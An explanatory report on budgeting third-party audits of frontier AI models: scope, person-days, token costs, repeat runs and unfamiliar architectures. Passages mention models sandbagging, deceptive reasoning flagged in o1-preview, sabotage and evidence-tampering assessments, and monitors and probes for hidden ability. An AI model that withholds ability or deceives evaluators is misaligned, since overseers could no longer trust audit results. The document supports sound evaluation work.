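In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed what it did not assess: the model's alignment, its potential for misuse, its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, its persuasive abilities and the effects of its widespread use. METR also dropped sabotage inside the developer, which it had assessed for GPT-5, because it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage should count and because a convincing assessment might need much closer work with OpenAI. It kept the part of that assessment about tampering with evidence. In June 2026, METR again prioritized capability over alignment for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expects that to change as models improve.

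The reason for an omission matters because it should affect how readers respond. If auditors leave out a risk because they think it is small, readers can weigh that judgement, but if the developer refused access, the risk may be large without anyone outside the developer knowing. In the hypothetical audit, the entry for the fourth module might read: "Refusals in languages other than English: not tested. Estimated at 15 person-days and ranked last of four. Reconsider if users report failures." This entry makes it clear that the audit can't support any claim about the model's refusals in general.

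### Who decides, and the pull of easy tests

The developer usually has more power in negotiating the scope because it can withhold access. The Frontier Model Forum says developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the developer judges what is meaningful. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

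Some of the developer's influence on scope is useful, because its staff know their systems better than outside auditors do and can point to results near a threshold, which saves days. But a developer can also shape an audit just by writing the document under review. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. METR was free to reject the report's reasoning, but it was still reviewing claims that Anthropic had framed.

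Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors define their own measures and criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An auditor can also wait for the release and test the public model without the developer's involvement, as METR did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The auditor then has full control of the scope but loses deeper access and the chance to affect the launch. An easier safeguard is to list in the scope what the auditors asked for and didn't get.

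Auditors can distort the scope of an audit themselves. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors easily end up examining what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk, often unintentionally. Automatic grading worsens this problem by favouring whatever a machine can score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

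The results of this drift are easy to find. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, complain that AI systems are still often assessed with static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short tests, which reveal little about real-world performance. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported results on its standard test of whether models refuse disallowed requests, while acknowledging that recent models score almost perfectly and that the test no longer usefully detects small changes. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and suited to automatic scoring, but METR found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when scored holistically.

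The scoring rule for modules has the same bias, because it divides by days and a ready-made test takes fewer days. Suppose the auditors in the hypothetical audit also worry that the model misleads people who work with it for weeks, and give this a 12% chance of changing the decision and a weight of 3. No test exists. Building one would take 20 person-days and running it another 10, for a score of 0.012, which would rank it last. If the test already existed, the score would be 0.036, which would rank it first. Spreading the building time over three audits would give about 0.022, enough for third place. But building and running the test would still take 30 of this audit's 35 testing days, so the team would have to build it between audits, with funding that no single audit provides.

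## Turning the scope into a schedule and a budget

The hypothetical audit now has three modules: sandbagging checks, cyber tasks and repeat biology tests. Together they take 35 of its 75 person-days, which is less than half. The other 40 go to work that the modules share. The auditors set aside 12 person-days for access and set-up, 13 for reading transcripts (the step-by-step records of what the model did), 8 for writing and the developer's check of the draft, and 7 as a reserve.

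### What has to wait for what

The work starts with set-up, when the auditors collect their accounts, connect the harness to the developer's interface and put the agreed security measures in place. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) say these measures should follow principles like time-limited access and least privilege (giving each tester only the permissions the work requires). The auditors then check that the model is running properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider can serve a model in a degraded state, for instance because of a faulty configuration, and that this is hard to spot from overall scores. It suggests running a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's own.

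Elicitation comes next. The auditors change a prompt, a tool or a setting, look at what happened and decide what to change next. They have to do this on tasks that they won't use for the final result, because otherwise they may tune their methods to those tasks. As a starting point, the International Network suggests 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. The absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than these percentages, so the hypothetical team tunes on 40 separate tasks and keeps all 150 of its original tasks for the main runs. Dividing the 150 by the suggested percentages would leave only 30 to 45 for the final measurement.

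Before the main runs, the auditors run a small batch to catch bugs and then freeze the harness, because changing it can affect results. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK institute's Inspect, the estimated time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, but two of the five models METR compared had significantly higher scores with the old software. A team that changes its harness halfway through the main runs can't easily separate the effect of that change from a real difference between configurations.

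Transcript review can start as soon as the first runs finish. Follow-up tests have to wait for it, because the auditors design them around what they find in the transcripts. The auditors can draft the description of their methods early, but the conclusions depend on the follow-up tests, and the developer can't check a draft that doesn't exist. The effort might fall like this, with elicitation, main runs and follow-up all counted as module work:

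| Person-days (illustration) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Modules | 12 | 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Transcript review | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Writing and developer's check | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Reserve | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The main runs start at 6 p.m. on the first Friday so that they can continue over the weekend, when the auditors are off. The draft goes to the developer on the Wednesday of the third week, which leaves two days for comments. Many developers would want longer.

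Extra staff would speed up transcript reading, but they can't make a two-hour run finish in one hour, raise the developer's cap on simultaneous runs, or get the developer's lawyers to read the draft sooner. Elicitation is also hard to divide among several people, because each change depends on the result of the last one.

A better way to save time is to prepare before access begins. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which the team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the results report before it starts bringing the new model into its systems. The auditors can also test the harness on the developer's previous model, write the software that will search transcripts for cheating or refusals, and settle the contract. The 75 person-days exclude this preparation, so the auditors' organisation will spend more staff time than that on the audit.

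The 13 eight-hour days for transcripts give the team 104 hours, or about 2.3 minutes for each of the 2,700 transcripts the main runs will produce. At a more realistic 20 minutes each, the team can read 312 of them, just under 12%. It has to rely on automated scanners for the rest, and to spend some of its reading time checking that the scanners agree with a human reader.

### What 2,700 runs cost

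The team runs its 150 tasks in three configurations: the release version, the same checkpoint with the filters off, and the filters-off version with prompts meant to draw out ability the model may be withholding. It repeats each task six times, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers charge by the token. With assumed averages of 2 million tokens and two hours per run, a price of $10 per million tokens and 50 runs in parallel, the calculation is:

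- 150 tasks × 6 repeats × 3 configurations = 2,700 runs
- 2,700 runs × 2 million tokens = 5.4 billion tokens
- 5,400 million tokens × $10 = $54,000
- 2,700 runs × 2 hours ÷ 50 = 108 hours

Starting at 6 p.m. on Friday means finishing at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, if nothing breaks. The $54,000 is 9% to 18% of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest assurance level, so the auditors' time probably costs much more than the computing.

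The assumed price of $10 per million tokens is probably too high. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 for cached input (text the provider has recently processed and stored) and $25 for output. Three parts fresh input to one part output averages $10. But an agent's harness usually resends the whole history to the model at every step, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeats. If 90% are cached input, 8% fresh input and 2% output, the average price falls to $1.35 and the bill to about $7,300.

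Published figures suggest that real costs are often nearer this lower price. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular published results from long cyberattack tests in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Any run that used the full allowance therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. Irregular, which limited its runs to 1,000 steps, paid from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

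Other evaluations had similar averages. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. But on one software benchmark from the same leaderboard, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the harness, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each cost about $14 per task in *Video2World* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build interactive simulations from videos. GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest score on that test and cost about $6 per task. At $14 each, the hypothetical audit's 2,700 runs would cost $37,800.

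*EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a benchmark of software problems with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. A pass is one attempt at every task by one configuration. The hypothetical audit makes 18 passes (six repeats in each of three configurations), which would cost about $40,000 at that price.

Some tasks take much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the UK institute's simulated network took about 15 hours and cost $168. If all 2,700 runs were like that, they would cost about $454,000 and take 34 days with 50 running in parallel, which is longer than the access window.

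Auditors should be careful about using cost figures from someone else's leaderboard. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that reported costs differed by a factor of up to 11.7 from standardised estimates based on token counts. It also found that a sample of medium-difficulty tasks can underestimate the cost of the full set. Auditors can measure the cost directly in the small trial run before the main runs, provided it includes some of the hardest tasks and they record fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately. They also need to budget for what the $54,000 leaves out, such as the models that grade answers and scan transcripts, and the machines that host the tasks.

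### A slower connection or a new checkpoint

If the developer halves the rate limit, so that only 25 runs can go at once, the main runs take 216 hours, or nine days, and finish on the Sunday evening before week three. They cost the same and need no extra person-days, but the auditors get complete results on Monday instead of the previous Wednesday. That leaves five working days for follow-up tests, writing and the developer's check.

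The auditors could make up the time by cutting the repeats from six to three, which halves the runs to 1,350 and brings the total back to 108 hours. This is easy if they attempt every task once in all three configurations before starting the second repeat. One such pass is 450 runs and takes 18 hours at full speed. If they have to stop early, they will have fewer repeats of everything. A team that finishes one configuration before starting the next could end up with six repeats of the first and none of the third.

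A new checkpoint disrupts the plan more. Suppose a replacement arrives on the Wednesday of week two, just as the main runs finish. If the team restarts all 2,700 runs that evening, they will finish by 6 a.m. on Monday and cost another $54,000, but the team won't have enough staff time to read all the transcripts. If reconnecting the harness takes 2 of the 7 reserve days and checking the old prompts takes another 2, then 3 are left for reading, enough for 72 of the 2,700 new transcripts. With the halved rate limit as well, the second set of runs would end at 6 p.m. on the last Friday, when the access window closes.

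A cheaper response is to run every task once in each configuration on the new checkpoint, which would cost $9,000 and take 18 hours, and to add repeats only where the results have clearly changed. The team could save more by choosing tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga tested this on eight benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30–70% of attempts. This cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and largely preserved the ranking of the agents.

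For an audit, though, that shortcut could miss the most important change. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks, according to McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. An auditor who had rerun only the tasks of middling difficulty might have found the new checkpoint slightly better and missed that it could now finish the hardest ones. Ndzomga also found that absolute scores were much harder to predict from the reduced set than rankings were. Auditors usually need the absolute scores, because a ranking doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

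### How many tokens to allow

The limit on tokens per run needs more thought than the price. If a run hits the limit, the auditors record a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with more tokens. The hypothetical team budgets for an average of 2 million tokens per run, and recent work by AISI suggests that a limit of about that size is too low for hard cyber tasks.

In the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular gave models from November 2025 or earlier far larger token allowances than usual. They also let the models replace older parts of their history with summaries, so a run could continue past the amount of text a model can read at once. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the allowance added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than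 older ones. AISI cautions that the samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then ran a more controlled experiment. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same simple harness. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its submitted answers were correct and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual allowance to a much larger one.

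| Benchmark | Usual allowance (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
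| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 tasks. The usual allowances for software tasks were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that tokens are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on those two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues reused data on 71 cybersecurity tasks and ten models, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

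Some of the gain comes from the scoring. A run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, so more tokens could never lower a score and could raise it through extra guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it didn't. This scoring is less of a problem for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in attempt has worked.

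The token allowance also affects forecasts. AISI estimates a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is less reliable because it is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, which is 12 hours according to AISI.

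The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need, which may be the most useful finding for planning. AISI compared the two across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, but it suggests that 2 million tokens is about right for tasks of around an hour and far too little for a day's work. No model completed AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

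More tokens don't help on every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on cybersecurity attack tasks rose with the budget. On defence tasks, in which agents investigate a security incident, more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better, often because the agent had already missed the important clue and used the rest of its budget on further searches.

*Beyond Success Rate* calculated from finished runs what the score would have been if each run had stopped at a smaller budget. Auditors can use the same method to plot score against budget from a single set of runs with one high limit. If the curve is still rising at that limit, the score is only a lower bound.

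### More tasks, more repeats or longer runs

With a fixed amount of compute, the auditors can test the model on more tasks, repeat each task more often, or let each run last longer. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on its result, while adding tasks also reduces the risk that the chosen ones are unusually easy or hard for this model.

A standard formula shows the difference. If *T* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of repeats, the variance of the average success rate is (*B* + *W* ÷ *R*) ÷ *T*. *B* is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between repeats of the same task. Suppose the true average is 50% and the rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points. Then *B* is 0.35² = 0.1225 and *W* is 0.25 − 0.1225 = 0.1275. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, follows for each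 plan:

| Plan for one configuration (illustration) | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 150 tasks, 6 repeats | 900 | 3.1 points |
| 150 tasks, 3 repeats | 450 | 3.3 points |
| 300 tasks, 3 repeats | 900 | 2.3 points |

Dropping from six repeats to three barely matters here, so it was a sensible response to the halved rate limit. Using the saved runs on new tasks would help much more. METR saw a similar effect when it expanded its own suite and roughly doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

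But a new task takes person-days to write and check, while repeating an existing one needs only computing. A team in the middle of a three-week window often has money for more runs but nobody free to write tasks, so extra repeats may be its best option. Repeats are also how it can catch rare behaviour, which an average over many tasks can hide.

Run length trades off more directly against the number of repeats. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the rate only from 67% to 70%, and only when the total was above about 23 million tokens. On the mathematics problems, some of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. Tasks in which the agent has to build on its earlier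 work seem to need one long run before repeats help much.

AISI relays a suggestion from Irregular to set the spending limit per attempt where the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) is lowest. With invented numbers, 100 attempts at $2 each with 5 successes cost $40 per success. At $6 each with 20 successes, the figure is $30, and at $20 each with 30 successes, it is about $67, so the limit would be $6. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but an audit that stopped there would report a success rate of 20% for a model that can reach 30%. To assess what a well-funded attacker could do, auditors should keep raising the limit until the success rate levels off or the money runs out.

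The hypothetical team could do this within its original budget by treating the hardest tasks separately:

| Part of the revised plan (illustration) | Runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 tasks × 4 repeats × 3 configurations | 1,560 | 2 million | 3.12 billion |
| 20 hardest tasks × 2 repeats, filters off | 40 | 50 million | 2.00 billion |
| Total | 1,600 | | 5.12 billion |

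This would cost $51,200 at the same price. If a 50-million-token run takes 50 hours, everything still fits into about 102 hours, provided the long runs start first. Two attempts at a hard task are too few to estimate well how often the model succeeds, but one success shows that it can do the task.

### How certification auditors set their hours

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) sets rules for how long certification audits of companies' quality, environmental and workplace-safety management systems should take, in *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). The certifier starts with the number of people whose work falls within the audit and looks up the average number of days for a company of that size and risk. The certifier then adds time for several sites or very complex processes, and subtracts time if the system is mature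 or the auditors already know it.

The rules also limit how much certifiers can shorten an audit. They can't cut more than 30% from the figure in the table, and they can't reduce the number of days by scheduling longer days. The audit itself, from the opening meeting to the closing one, should typically take up at least 80% of the total time. Certifiers have to record the reasons for their calculation and give them to the client. IAF warns that two auditors for half a day may achieve less than one auditor for a full day.

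A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies the same approach to companies' AI management systems. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) made the annex on audit time mandatory and counted only the people involved in developing, running or otherwise managing AI over its life cycle. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, a company that produces AI systems needs 5 auditor-days if it has up to 10 such people and 13 if it has 126 to 175. Sensiba's figures for a company that also develops, provides or uses AI in other roles are 6.5 and 17.5 auditor-days for the same headcounts.

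These figures are far below 75 person-days, mainly because the auditors examine how a company manages its AI and don't have to find out what a model can do. Headcount would be a poor starting point for a model audit, because a model isn't quicker to test when fewer people built it. The number of configurations and risks in the scope would be a more natural basis, but calibrating it would require data from many completed audits, and few auditors publish how many person-days they spent.

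The limits on cutting time are easier to adopt. The hypothetical audit meets the 80% rule only if set-up counts as auditing. Set-up, modules and transcript review take 60 of the 75 person-days, which is exactly 80%, but without set-up the share is 64%. The 30% limit would help auditors negotiate with a developer. If the developer shortened the window from 15 business days to 10, the same five auditors would have 50 person-days, a cut of a third. Under a rule like the IAF's, they couldn't accept that cut without reducing the scope, even if they worked twelve-hour days.

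## Estimating effort when the system's design is unfamiliar

The hypothetical team budgets 12 person-days for access and set-up, assuming that its software will work on the new model much as it did on the last one. If the developer has changed how the system is built, some of that software will fail, and the auditors have to estimate the repair work before they have seen much of the system. AEF-1's 20 business days for "substantially novel" systems may help them argue for a longer window, but that figure doesn't indicate which tasks will take longer.

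### What can be new, and which work it disturbs

Question sets and black-box tests can be reused on almost any system that takes and returns text. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reused 76 tasks from METR's earlier report on OpenAI's o1-preview, added 7 AI research tasks, and kept a separate set for developing the harness. Harnesses, elicitation and graders (the programs or models that score answers) usually need adapting. White-box tools may need rebuilding because they read particular parts of a network that a new design may not have.

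| What is new | Carries over | Needs adapting | May need rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network type | question sets, black-box tests | scoring based on word probabilities | white-box tools |
| Reasoning hidden or not in words | tasks, grading of final answers | elicitation | monitors that read the reasoning |
| Routing between models | tasks, graders | run plan, logging | little |
| Long-term memory | single-session tasks | harness, handling of repeats | tests that span many sessions |
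| Teams of agents | task goals | harness, token limits, transcript review | graders that assume one agent |
| Developer's own harness | task goals | tools, prompts, answer formats | little |

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back over the earlier text each time they produce a word. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, called its state, and updates it with each word. Hybrid models contain both kinds of layer. Diffusion language models start with masked or scrambled text and refine the whole passage over several steps. Auditors who only exchange text with the model may hardly notice the difference. But a tool that traces which earlier words the model attended to won't work on a pure state-space model, which has no attention, and auditors of a diffusion model have to decide at which step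 to measure.

A model's reasoning may be hidden because the developer withholds the chain of thought, which auditors can request, or because the model reasons in its activations and never produces text that they could request. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) describes activations as illegible blocks of numbers from which researchers had extracted only simple concepts. OpenAI used GPT-4o to scan o1-preview's written reasoning, and it flagged about 0.8% of some 100,000 responses as deceptive. This method would not work on a model that doesn't reason in words.

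Routing, memory and teams of agents mostly change how many runs the auditors need and how they interpret the results. Suppose the product in the hypothetical audit has a router, a program that picks one of two models for each task. If the auditors can query each model directly, testing both in full doubles the main runs from 2,700 to 5,400 and the running time from 108 to 216 hours. If they can't, and the router sends only 2% of tasks to the stronger model, 54 of the 2,700 runs will reach it.

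If a model has long-term memory, repeated runs are not independent, because the model may still have notes from its first attempt when it makes its sixth. The auditors can wipe the memory between runs, but then they won't see anything the model does only after many sessions. To test for such behavior, they need to run the sessions in sequence, and ten two-hour sessions take 20 hours however many runs the developer allows at once.

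A team of five agents would produce five transcripts per run, or 13,500 in all. The hypothetical auditors, who have time to read 312 transcripts, would then read 2.3% of the total instead of nearly 12%.

### METR's two weeks with o1

OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering, and METR's existing software was poorly suited to it. METR received an early version of the model on August 26, the smaller o1-mini on August 28, and o1-preview itself on September 3. Testing ended on September 9, so METR had 14 days with some version of the model but only 6 with o1-preview.

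On METR's basic harness, both o1 models had trouble using tools and responding to feedback, and o1-preview scored below existing public models. Yet both seemed better than the public models at making plans, suggesting corrections and writing code in one step. METR adapted the harness to those strengths by having the o1 models advise other models and by choosing among several options at each step. The resulting agents did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did on the basic harness. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller, mixed effects on other models, which suggests that its low early scores came largely from a mismatch with the harness.

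METR ran out of time with improvements still to make. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits of the models. OpenAI reports that METR therefore could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, and that METR expected scores to rise with more compute per answer or a little fine-tuning. A slow connection also made the results on seven AI research tasks hard to compare with those of other models.

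The number of failures that look fixable is more useful than the first score for planning the rest of an engagement. But sorting fixable failures from real limitations is slow and error-prone. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that detecting and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. Auditors will overestimate the model if they mistake a real limitation for a temporary fault, and underestimate it if they miss a fault that is easy to fix.

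Developers can save auditors some of this work by providing a set-up guide, as OpenAI did when it gave METR one for the Codex harness in June 2026. Such a guide could replace days of trial and error, although METR doesn't report how much time OpenAI's guide saved.

Even with instructions for a developer's harness, auditors still have to decide whether to use it, so they should budget time to compare it with their existing one. When METR tried Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on its own harness. METR couldn't run both harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for different workflows.

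### How far white-box tools transfer

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the access they need. Red-teaming needs only black-box access. Methods such as steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need the activations of individual layers. Steering vectors push the model towards a behaviour, and sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can interpret. Tracing a complete circuit through the network needs even more access. Researchers developed most of these tools on transformers.

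*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) is the most direct test of whether interpretability methods developed for transformers work on other architectures. It covers three methods, applied to Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent networks, which carry a compressed state forward from word to word.

They began with steering, averaging the difference in activations between examples of a behaviour and its opposite, then adding the result to the model's activations as it ran. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and at most 0.2 in a similar transformer. Neither model's sycophancy changed much. At around 7 billion parameters, the effects for some behaviours were smaller but more consistent in RWKV than in the transformer Llama 2.

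The tuned lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next word, also worked. As in transformers, the guesses improved from layer to layer. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the input words, because Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read and produce words. An auditor who didn't know this could easily misread the output.

The last experiment is the closest to a sandbagging check. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and a similar transformer to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on easy "Alice" questions. The probes could still pick out the right answers to hard "Bob" questions, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

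Two of the three experiments needed only light changes to existing code. The methods transferred well because they use the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and both transformers and recurrent networks have one. Paulo and colleagues also tried steering the recurrent state directly. This worked, and adding it to ordinary steering made the effect slightly stronger. An auditor who wants to do this must ask the developer for access to the state, which an access list written for transformers won't include. The study excluded a hybrid model because it didn't meet the researchers' definition of a recurrent network.

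Tools that depend on the details of a network's structure are harder to reuse on a different design. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The Mamba model has 24 layers, twice as many as Pythia, because its designers arranged the same kinds of operation differently. Auditors therefore can't assume a probe that works best at layer 8 of one model will work best at layer 8 of the other.

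A tool can also run without errors and still give misleading results. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that circuits in Mamba and a transformer had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23. These scores depend heavily on how the researchers defined similarity, but they are a reason to check what a familiar-looking feature does in the new model before relying on it.

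Some of the evidence on diffusion models comes from image generators. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, Flux 1. The autoencoders reproduced its activations accurately, produced features that were easier to interpret than individual neurons, and let the researchers steer the images. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, and *WriteSAE* (2026) applies them to recurrent state, so auditors have earlier work to build on for both.

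Auditors normally have to refit probes, lenses, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders for each new model, even when the architecture stays the same, because each tool depends on a particular model's activations. With a new architecture, they also have to find where to measure and check that the measurements still mean the same thing. All of these studies used models far smaller than a frontier system, and the researchers could change the network freely, which auditors working through a developer's interface often can't.

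### Whether architecture is the right thing to worry about

A sceptic could argue that auditors should plan around the harness and the model's behaviour and mostly ignore the network type. METR's experience supports this. Its trouble with o1-preview came from how the model behaved in a harness. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changing the harness alone seemed to change the estimated time horizon by a factor of more than 2.5. The interface also didn't let METR request several candidate responses at once, so the harness used more tokens per action, and METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used.

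Architecture probably matters little to the effort a black-box audit takes, but past audits can't show this because the models they cover vary so little in design. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 13 reports from March 2023 to November 2025, and no developer has announced a state-space or diffusion design for any of the models in them. If all the models share one basic design, differences in effort between the audits must come from something other than that design.

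A new architecture could still make a black-box audit longer in two ways. If the model reasons only in activations, auditors can't check for sandbagging by reading its reasoning, as METR did. They might also be unable to save time by arguing that the model is a small step up from an earlier one. Replacing that argument could take more work than repairing any single tool.

### Starting from past audits

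The simplest way to estimate a piece of work is to look up how long similar work took. Suppose a team's records show that set-up took 9, 11 and 16 person-days in its last three audits, and that the 16-day set-up followed a change of interface. If the new model also has an unfamiliar interface, 16 is a better starting point than the average of 12.

Auditors without such records will find little published data on audit hours by architecture. OpenAI's account of the o1-preview evaluation and METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max give dates of access but not hours worked, and Paulo and colleagues describe their code changes as light without saying how long the changes took.

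The dates of METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max audit are useful for estimating delays. METR first got access to the model on November 4, 2025, and received another checkpoint on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. An estimate that left no time for repeated work would have been too low for this audit, even though the model was closely related to one METR already knew.

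Software engineers have tried to measure the cost of unfamiliarity directly. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a model, fitted to 161 software projects, that predicts effort from the size of a program in thousands of lines:

- effort in person-months = 2.94 × size^*E* × adjustments for staff, tools and so on
- *E* = 0.91 + 0.01 × the sum of five scale factors

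One of the scale factors is "precedentedness", which is how closely a project resembles earlier ones. Its value falls from 6.20 for a thoroughly unprecedented project through 4.96, 3.72, 2.48 and 1.24 to 0 for a thoroughly familiar one. The rating depends on how well the organisation understands the product's objectives, how much experience it has with related systems, whether new hardware and procedures are being developed at the same time, and how much the project needs new architectures or algorithms. Auditors could similarly ask whether they know what they are looking for in a model, whether they have tested anything like it, whether the developer is still changing it, and whether they need new methods.

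Because the factor is part of an exponent, novelty increases effort by a larger percentage in larger projects. For a program of 100,000 lines, each step on the scale changes the effort by about 6%, and going from thoroughly familiar to thoroughly unprecedented multiplies it by 100^0.062, or 1.33. For a million lines, the multiplier is 1.53.

COCOMO's numbers don't transfer to audits. The hypothetical audit's 75 person-days are just under four of COCOMO's 152-hour person-months, or the effort for a program of about 1,300 lines if the other factors are average. At that size, the formula adds less than 2% for a thoroughly unprecedented project. COCOMO's penalty grows with size mainly because large teams spend more time communicating and fitting parts together, whereas a single tool that doesn't work can disrupt a small audit. The manual's advice to calibrate the model with local records is more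 useful to auditors than its coefficients.

### Three guesses and a short trial

When historical data are lacking, the COCOMO manual suggests asking experts for a lowest, a likely and a highest figure. Suppose the hypothetical team planned to use existing probes in its sandbagging checks and then learns that the model is a hybrid. It thinks rebuilding its white-box tools will take 3 person-days at best, 8 most likely and 25 at worst. A standard formula from a project-planning method called PERT counts the likely figure four times:

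- average: (3 + 4 × 8 + 25) ÷ 6 = 10 person-days
- spread (roughly the standard deviation): (25 − 3) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.7 person-days

The average is higher than the most likely figure because the work could take up to 17 days more than that figure but at most 5 days less. The average also exceeds the audit's entire 7-day reserve by 3 days. Under the probability curve usually used with this formula, the work has about a three in four chance of needing more than 7 days.

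The estimate depends on three guesses, and the worst case is usually the hardest to guess. If the team changes the worst case from 25 days to 40, the average rises to 12.5 days and the spread to about 6.2 days. *COBRA*, a paper on estimating software costs by Briand, El Emam and Bomarius, notes that the weaknesses of individual methods have led some people to recommend using several together. The team could do this by checking its three guesses against its past audits and investigating any large disagreement.

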